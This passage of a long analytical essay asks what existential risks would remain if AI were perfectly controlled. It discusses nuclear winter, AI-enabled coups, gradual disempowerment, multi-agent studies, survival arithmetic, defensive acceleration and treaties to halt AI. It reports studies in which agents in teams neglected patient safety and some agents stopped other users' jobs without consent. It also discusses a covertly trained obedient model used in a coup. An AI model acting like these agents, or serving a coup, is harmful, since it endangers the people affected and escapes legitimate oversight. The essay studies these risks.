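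The model measures the welfare of states and leaves out accidental nuclear war and harm to other countries. It gives a reason to doubt that every shift towards defence makes people safer, but it doesn't show that people should welcome a shift towards offence.

### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere, and scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory have calculated much smaller amounts for a regional war. Even in the worst case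 Xia and colleagues modelled, roughly 1 billion of the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion would survive the first two years.

RAND's 2025 study of extinction, which judged pathogens the greater concern, also considered what would happen if an AI could launch every nuclear weapon. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the population. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that people are too numerous and spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to target them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland.

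Forecasters also consider extinction by nuclear war unlikely. In the 2022 tournament that asked about engineered pathogens, the median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction by nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while the experts on each subject thought the opposite. RAND's physical reasons for expecting survivors seem to be stronger evidence than these forecasts, but they apply to today's arsenals. The world had more than five times as many warheads during the 1980s, and AI could make it cheap to build that many again.

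Nuclear war may contribute to extinction more by exposing survivors to other threats than by killing everyone directly. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers direct extinction unlikely but points out that a war could lead states to release biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. According to The Sociable, RAND similarly allowed that a capable attacker might combine several methods.

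A state might also build a worse weapon because its nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. If a rival's AI could find its submarines and shoot down its missiles, the state might look for a threat that no interceptor could stop. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox for use in missiles even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. RAND also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases could heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. Releasing them would be slow and hard to hide, but interceptors couldn't stop it. A government would have to be desperate to build a weapon that could kill its own people, but an AI that was only intent-aligned would help if ordered to.

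## Controlled AI used by a ruler or shaped by competition

A government that trusts its AI to fight foreign enemies can also use it against its own citizens, and a company that trusts its AI can use it to replace its staff. Better control makes both easier, because few people would hand an army or a business to machines that might disobey. Either could cause an existential catastrophe by permanently taking power away from most people, but that loss of power would not by itself cause extinction.

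### The trade-off between takeover and misuse

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligning AI lowers the risk of an AI takeover but plausibly raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. They consider AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, and they use "alignment" to mean roughly intent alignment. Somebody who wants to subjugate a country has to carry out a long plan, and an aligned AI would follow that plan to the end, while an AI with its own goals would be a poor tool for it.

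Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this danger follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want, so they can use it to dominate everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI could in principle be aligned with the interests of everyone, which would leave no outsiders to harm. In their view, whether alignment research increases misuse depends on the methods developers actually use.

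Current methods of controlling AI appear to work for almost any goal. In constitutional AI, for example, one model judges another's answers against written principles, and the second model learns from those judgements. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the method, acknowledges that it also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and can make a model more or less honest, or more or less inclined to seek power. This requires access to the model's inner workings. Its developers have that access, and so does a government that can coerce them, a thief who steals the model, or anyone if the model is open-weight.

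This evidence shows that alignment methods can serve bad aims, but not how much they add to the risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative, and they don't conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment. Nielsen argued that alignment brings dangerous discoveries sooner by making AI more profitable, but the trade-off Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe would exist even if alignment didn't speed up AI progress.

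They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI keeps the goals its operators had at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which it adopts whatever goals they have later. Suppose a parliament has engineers train the army's AI to defend the constitution, and the president, who commands the army, later orders the AI to arrest the parliament. An AI statically aligned with the parliament's original goal would refuse, while one dynamically aligned with the president would obey. But the statically aligned AI would also resist the parliament if it tried to correct a mistake in the original goal.

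Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many social measures to reduce both risks. Slower races between companies or states would leave more time for all kinds of safety work. Independent assessments before release, legal liability for harm and checks on customers' identities should also help. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives the model to people who would misuse it.

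Most of these measures restrain companies and their customers, but they would do much less to restrain a government, which can change the liability law and dismiss the assessors.

### AI-enabled coups

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and those people can refuse orders. Hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in August 1991 and failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

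Plotters who need fewer people are also harder to catch. Suppose a coup requires 100 officers, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 13%. If AI can do most of the officers' tasks and five people are enough, that chance rises to about 90%.

A head of state could stage a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AIs that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could keep its strongest model for private use, so that no one outside the company had an AI good enough to discover the plot. An engineer could secretly train a model to obey the engineer, and then sell it to the army. The army would not really control that model, so a control method that worked for every legitimate operator would prevent this third kind of coup, but it would make the first two easier.

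Governments could require military AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, or to act only when several officials agree. Courts and parliaments could have AIs as capable as the president's. But limits built into military AI protect people only if the president can't order engineers to remove them.

The offence–defence balance describes only part of this danger. It matters in open fighting, where cheap drones might help a small force suppress a large population, or help the population rebel. But an army that could defeat any attacker spending less than ten times as much would not protect a country from whoever gives that army its orders, and would make it harder for other countries to remove a tyrant.

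### How tyranny could lead to extinction

Hardly any tyrant would want human extinction. The greater danger is that nobody could stop a tyrant from doing something that risked it.

In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's factories, bridges and power supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, and many officials and officers did not carry it out, whereas obedient machines would have. The order would not have caused human extinction, but a future ruler in the same state of mind might have weapons that could.

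Control would help with another common failing of tyranny, which is that officials are afraid to report bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, frightened officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. An obedient AI would have no such fear and would give an accurate count if the ruler asked for one. Some tyrants would therefore make fewer disastrous mistakes, although others would ignore the count.

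Past tyrants needed farmers, guards, doctors and engineers, so they could not let everyone else die. If robots did all this work, a tyrant might let everyone die except a court of fifty people. A group that small might die out within a few generations, in which case the tyrant would have caused human extinction without intending to.

All these cases require an unusual ruler, and most also require technology that doesn't exist yet. If permanent tyranny had a 10% chance and one in 50 such tyrannies ended in extinction, this route would add 10 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe but only 0.2 to the risk of extinction.

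### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people, and that AI could end this need.

In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Wages will then shrink as a share of the economy, and companies will have less reason to make things for ordinary people.

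Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that rely mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its police and civil servants, might have even less reason to respond to its citizens. Culture has also depended on people to spread it. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it used to disappear with them, but AIs could keep spreading it.

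It is hard to use one of these systems to repair another. If the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people come to depend on the state when it no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that money lobbying against limits on its use.

Every AI in this account may be doing what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, because the harm comes from people and institutions following their own incentives.

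They describe two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. This could happen even if incomes were rising. If people's incomes grew by 3% a year and food prices by 8%, after 30 years they could afford only about a quarter as much food.

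### Would obedient AIs warn people?

The obvious objection is that an honest and very capable AI could tell its users that they were losing influence and help them work out an agreement to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests and keep pace with faster competitors.

Good advice would correct people's ignorance, but many of those who cause the problem would gain from causing it. Suppose a company can save $10 million a year by replacing its staff, at a cost of $30 million to the rest of society. Even if the owners get both figures accurately from their AI, they may still go ahead because they bear almost none of the $30 million. If 100 companies do the same, they save $1 billion a year and everyone else loses $3 billion.

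On these numbers, an agreement to prevent the change would save society $2 billion a year overall, enough to compensate every company and leave something for everyone else. AIs could draft the terms and check that companies kept to them. Governments would still have to enforce the agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. The warning would be most useful early, while people's votes still count and employers still need their work.

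Ownership might also protect people. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people owned only 1% of it, they would still have ten times today's total wealth. But most people own little, and property is valuable only as long as others respect the owner's claim to it. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

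*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give parliaments and courts time to adapt. Since the harm in these scenarios comes from many small changes, people would also have more chances to reverse it than in a sudden takeover, at least at first.

### From single systems to groups

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that good behaviour in single AI systems does not generally carry over to groups. Aligned systems can form a harmful group, and a well-behaved group can do harm once it interacts with people and institutions, so developers have to establish alignment again at each level. The hope that everyone's AI will help everyone coordinate assumes that good behaviour does carry over.

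One of Großmann's examples is software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends even more patrols there. The patrols become concentrated in one place even though the software does what the police asked.

Großmann also cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. In another, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting ones after talking in private. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies show that safety training does not automatically carry over to groups, but they leave open whether perfectly controlled AIs would have the same problems.

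Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why such failures happen. They asked a single Claude agent and a team of nine agents running on the same model to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team had one manager and eight coders, who each wrote part of the program. In the exercise, sepsis was fatal if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

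No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single agent, which means they missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability therefore did not predict how well its teams would behave.

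Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results on the news task less well.

Some of this behaviour was obedience, since each coder worked only on the part the manager had assigned. Better intent alignment might not change that. Neither asking agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

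Those agents all worked towards one goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to a world in which everybody has a loyal AI. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could send each other messages. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

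| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of finished changes, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent met one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

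Agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. With the shared computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Some other models were more aggressive. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Many of these failures were easy to fix. With clearer instructions, the separate Opus 5 agents scored 95% on the clinic task, higher than the single agent. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, and requiring agents to read their messages before ordering helped with the group bookings. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that loyal AIs can't cooperate.

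But each repair needed somebody with authority over the whole group, and Paliskara and colleagues note that such a lead will not always be available. Competing companies or rival states would have to agree on one. The users in these scenarios also had goals that allowed useful compromises, and rivals do not always have such goals. A single AI that served all of humanity would avoid the problem, but whoever controlled it would be close to having a singleton.

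### From lost influence to extinction

The offence–defence balance affects gradual disempowerment only indirectly, because nobody is attacking. If defence is easy, a country can keep people in charge of its army and economy without fearing conquest by a neighbour that has automated both. A more useful quantity is how much a company or country loses by holding back when its competitors don't.

Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live and might lose the means to get them. They quote a much bolder forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch expected an economy of machines that could sustain itself without people. His estimate is one person's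 judgement, and it was not conditional on the control problem being solved.

If every AI obeys its operator, the operators should be the last people to go hungry, because they could order their AIs to grow food and build shelters for them. Disempowerment could kill billions of poorer people without causing human extinction.

For everyone to die, the harm would have to reach the owners too, and they would have to be unable to stop it. Pollution could meet both conditions. Suppose a thousand companies each cause 0.1% of the pollution that is making the Earth uninhabitable. Any owner can order their company to stop polluting, but that removes only 0.1% of the pollution and destroys the business. All the owners might understand the danger and still keep going, each waiting for the others to stop.

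Humanity could die out this way even if AI were perfectly controlled, but the process would probably be slow, and the owners would have strong reasons to make a deal before it was too late. Some people might also survive in sealed shelters. Extinction by this route is therefore probably much less likely than most people permanently losing their influence.

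## When one technological advance makes other routes to extinction irrelevant

An advance that changes one danger can also change how much the others matter. A route to extinction is redundant if it no longer affects the overall probability, because something else has already settled the outcome. This can happen in three ways:

- Protection: an advance closes the route. A superintelligence that could deflect any asteroid would make asteroids irrelevant.
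- Pre-emption: another danger acts first. If an uncontrolled superintelligence is going to kill everyone in 2040, a pathogen that somebody would have released in 2050 makes no difference.
- Futile control: a weapon is so cheap and deadly that somebody will use it to kill everyone, whether or not people control their AI.

One route to extinction usually makes others only partly irrelevant. Suppose an uncontrolled AI has a 90% chance of causing extinction, and an engineered pathogen independently has a 5% chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so eliminating the pathogen would lower it by only half a percentage point. If researchers solve the control problem, only the pathogen's 5% remains. Someone who expects rogue AI to kill everyone can reasonably ignore pathogens now, but would have to worry about them once the control problem was solved.

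If the two numbers were reversed, solving control would lower the total by only half a point. For that to happen, a weapon would have to be both cheap and able to kill everyone, and nobody has shown that one exists. Bostrom's easy nukes, for example, would leave survivors. Controlled AI would also have to be useless for defence. Since both conditions would have to hold, solving control is unlikely to be completely futile.

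### What protection requires

A protective technology makes a danger irrelevant only if it arrives before the weapon, covers enough people, keeps up with new weapons and stays in use. Smallpox shows how hard it is to meet all four conditions. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, mostly because the vaccine did not reach them. After vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today would have no protection if somebody recreated the virus.

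How many people a defence must protect depends on its aim. Preventing mass death means protecting billions. If Vermeer is right that a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover, preventing extinction might take only some well-protected communities that can feed themselves. A defence could therefore stop a weapon from causing extinction long before it could protect everyone from that weapon.

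Defences can keep up with natural threats more easily than with human attackers. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Asteroids can't adapt to that technique, but a human attacker looks for whatever the defence doesn't cover. Suppose a new kind of weapon appears every ten years, and each time there is a 95% chance that protection arrives first. The chance that it does so for all ten weapons in a century is only about 60%.

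A defence can also create a new danger. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that people who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

### State risks, step risks and the order of arrival

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from step risks, which come with a transition. Moving faster reduces state risks, just as a soldier is less likely to be shot if he keeps his head above the parapet for half as long. It does not necessarily reduce step risks. Running across a minefield twice as fast, for example, does not halve the chance of stepping on a mine.

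Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Solving the control problem makes that step much safer, but existing state risks continue until somebody reduces them. The AI may also help people invent new weapons, each with its own step risk.

Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technologically possible. If so, they could not avoid dangerous technologies for ever, but they could influence which came first. In 2003 Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the danger from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer.

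Suppose the step to superintelligence carries a 20% risk and the step to nanotechnology a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 28%.

At that time Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. By 2014 he gave more weight to delay, mainly because it would allow more time to work on control. If the extra time cut the risk from superintelligence to 8%, developing nanotechnology first would carry a total risk of about 17% and would be the safer order.

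Once researchers have solved the control problem, the main reason to delay superintelligence disappears. If superintelligence carries only a 1% risk of extinction, the total risk is 1% if it arrives before nanotechnology and about 11% if it arrives after. But this assumes that superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. A singleton could probably do that. If many people owned obedient superintelligences, some might order their AIs to build nanoweapons, and the early arrival of superintelligence would make the danger come sooner.

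The risk of delaying superintelligence depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Bostrom thought that waiting ten years would add very little existential risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must be extremely difficult. If that step is still ahead of us, rogue AI probably isn't the explanation, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. That would be a reason to worry more about other dangers, especially those that come before AI.

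Readers answered that an AI could destroy its makers without then colonising space. One added that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the difficult step is already behind us. If that step was the origin of life, for example, the lack of visible aliens is no evidence of danger ahead. With so many possible explanations, the argument gives only a weak reason to raise estimates of the risk from other causes.

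### The arithmetic of survival

Let h_t be the risk of extinction in year t, given that people have survived until then. The chance of surviving T years is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T).

A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Halving the yearly risk to 0.05% raises the chance of surviving 1,000 years to 61%, but extinction is still certain in the long run. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the chance of surviving for all time is about 93%.

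When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is roughly e to the power of minus their sum. If the risk halves every 50 years, the sum never exceeds about 7.3%, whereas it grows without limit if the risk is constant.

A risk that keeps falling for ever can still make extinction certain. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on. The chance of survival is then about 79% after 1,000 years and 40% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero.

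An advance that reduces a danger once and then stops improving can therefore only postpone extinction by that route. The difference between a constant and a falling risk matters less over shorter periods. In the first century, the constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction, and the risk that halves every 50 years adds up to 5.3%.

### Does faster progress make people safer?

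In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this kind of sum to study whether faster technological progress raises or lowers existential risk. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. Otherwise, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Stopping permanently is the worst choice, since the present risk would then continue for ever.

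For example, suppose a weapon takes 30 years to develop, protection against it takes 35, and the world runs a 2% risk each year in between. The total risk over those five years is almost 10%. If all research goes twice as fast, the world is exposed for only two and a half years, and the total risk is about 5%.

Their second model explains why technology might become safer. People can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

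k · A^α · x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety, and k is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the risk depends on technology and on x. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the risk when people don't change x. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves. The risk is then 2 × ¼, or half of what it was before.

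People also have more reason to pay for safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. If both effects are strong enough, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality. If extra consumption keeps too much of its value, people never spend enough on safety and catastrophe eventually happens.

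One illustrative simulation starts with today's risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk begins to fall around 2050, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would skip about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 points. The effect is small because most of the risk would still lie ahead.

A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But these results are mainly about state risks. If the danger comes from developing each technology, developing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, unless running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another. In that case, speed increases the risk.

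The case for speed should therefore be stronger after researchers solve the control problem, because the largest step risk will be gone. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, before then, someone weighing abundance against extinction might in some cases prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

Even if the control problem is solved, faster progress helps only if protection speeds up as much as the weapons do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress in a decade, and the last century produced atomic bombs and biological weapons as well as penicillin. In the earlier example of the weapon and its protection, if AI cuts the time to develop the weapon from 30 years to 15, but protection still takes 35 because it depends on medical trials, construction and treaties, the period of exposure grows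 from 5 years to 20, and the risk from 10% to 33%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this problem and give an algebraic example in which speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

Wealth may not make governments cautious either. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can lead states to pay for dangerous technology however rich they are. The nuclear powers are evidence for this, since they are much richer than they were in 1950 and are still improving their weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model has a single planner who weighs consumption against safety, and it leaves out rivals who might attack.

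A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it may be better to lower the peak by spending more on safety, rather than rush past it. This applies quite well to a world in which the control problem has been solved, because the AI could do much of the safety work if its owners asked.

### What remains of Ord's estimate

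In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. The next largest risks were engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity, at 1 in 30 each. Ord put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. These were one philosopher's judgements in 2020, well before AI could do most of what it does now. The estimates also cover outcomes such as permanent tyranny, so the risk of extinction alone would be lower.

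If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. The chance of escaping every risk except unaligned AI is then 5/6 divided by 9/10, or about 92.6%, which leaves a risk of 7.4%. (Ord's separate figures for the other dangers combine to closer to 9%, because he gave only rough numbers.) On these figures, solving the control problem would remove more than half of the total risk, but much would remain.

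Aligned AI might also change the other risks. The following table spreads the 7.4% evenly over the century and shows the result under five assumptions:

| Effect of aligned AI on the other risks | Risk over the century |
|---|---|
| No effect | 7.4% |
| Halves them from the start | 3.8% |
| Cuts them by 90% from the start | 0.8% |
| Cuts them by 90% after 30 years | 2.8% |
| Raises them by half from the start | 10.9% |

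If protection takes 30 years to arrive, people face most of the 2.8% risk before then. If AI instead raises the other risks by half, for instance by helping more people make pathogens, solving control still lowers the total risk from 16.7% to 10.9%. The other risks would have to more than double for the total to return to Ord's estimate.

The risks are also probably not independent, because a tense rivalry between great powers could make states careless with AI and more willing to develop biological weapons. If solving the control problem in every country required easing that rivalry, the remaining risk would be below 7.4%.

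### Accelerating defence

Differential technological development aims to change the relative speed of research so that protection arrives before the weapon. In the example where the weapon takes 30 years and protection takes 35, speeding up only the protective research by 25% would deliver protection in 28 years, two years before the weapon. This would remove the five-year period of exposure, whereas doubling the speed of all research would only halve it.

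Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will be developed eventually, it still matters when each one arrives, who has it and what else exists by then. This is his answer to the common objection that trying to steer technology is futile because somebody will develop anything that is possible. He also observes that scientists who call it futile to cut a field's funding rarely say the same about increasing it.

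Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. According to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, he later said its central distinction was between defence-dominant and offence-dominant worlds, and argued that many of the darkest periods in history came when attackers had a large advantage. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that make attack harder.

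Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the approach "d/acc", for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. He favours decentralisation because a single authority strong enough to protect everyone could also rule everyone. His model is closer to democratic Switzerland than to a feudal lord's castle. Defences such as clean indoor air protect people without anyone having to watch them, which makes d/acc a direct alternative to Bostrom's Panopticon.

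A year after the first essay, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality, and the use of cryptography in government identity systems. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the essay. The incubator's co-founder Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first international AI safety summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world.

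Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defenders will keep up because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their doubt is reasonable when it comes to preventing mass death, but preventing extinction would be easier if protecting a few thousand people were enough.

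Defensive tools can also provoke rivals, as a missile shield does by weakening the threat of retaliation. Similarly, if a government secretly vaccinated its army against a rare disease, other countries might suspect that it planned to release that disease.

The risk of provocation is lowest when a defence protects everybody, including the rival, and doesn't make attacks easier. Air filters and a vaccine shared with every country meet this test, but a missile shield for one country doesn't. A program that finds software flaws is somewhere in between, because its owner can either report the flaws or exploit them.

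By late 2026 governments and companies were paying for parts of this programme, such as Project Glasswing and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, often without using Buterin's name for it. But Glasswing's long list of unfixed flaws shows that protection can easily fall behind even when defenders get the best tool first.

### Halting AI development

Buterin also wants a way to slow AI development in case defence isn't ready. In his second essay, he proposes making the people who use, supply or build AI legally liable for harm. If that isn't enough, he would add a "soft pause" built into computer hardware, according to Coinlive. This would let the world cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

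Barnett and Scher recommend a much longer international halt, which could last for decades. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They compare this plan with three other futures: an American national project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI.

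They rate each future for loss of control, misuse, war and harmful "lock-in", such as a permanent dictatorship. Universal and lasting control would remove the first of these dangers. Their ratings for the other three are:

| Future | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | Medium | Medium |
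| Threats of sabotage | Low | High | Medium |

A halt therefore looks safest even without the danger of rogue AI. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they cover catastrophes well short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that humanity could probably survive war, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, and calls for a halt mainly to prevent an AI takeover. If that is right, solving control would greatly weaken the case for a halt as a way to prevent extinction.

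Their draft agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it at a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden group of chips would pose little threat at first.

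Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If they made training three times as efficient every year, after five years a legal training run could do what had previously taken 243 times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. These restrictions would be much harder to enforce than limits on training, because research may require only a notebook and so lack the high electricity use that can help reveal a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, but neither would reliably expose a secret government laboratory.

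A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and the gap between the leading American and Chinese models has since narrowed. A deal between the two countries alone might add a couple of years. Scher and colleagues admit that a global agreement would have serious costs, including the loss of useful AI, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and some new opportunities for authoritarian rule.

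Delaying better AI also carries risk. If dangers other than rogue AI total 7.4% a century, as calculated from Ord's figures, a 20-year halt exposes people to about 1.5 percentage points of that risk. The delay probably adds less risk than this, since better AI might not have removed all those dangers, and the draft agreement would let people keep using existing systems to work on defence. A halt would be worth the delay if it lowered the risk from rogue AI by more than 1.5 points, which seems likely as long as nobody has solved control. If every developer already has a control method that keeps working, the case for a halt would have to rest on reducing misuse and war.

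The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten proposed in 2024, would halt training only when AI came too close to escaping human control. Governments might sign it more readily because it would require little of them until the danger was near. But if the control problem were solved, this condition would never be met, so the treaty would not restrain a government or a cult with an obedient AI. A treaty against the remaining risk would need a different trigger, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

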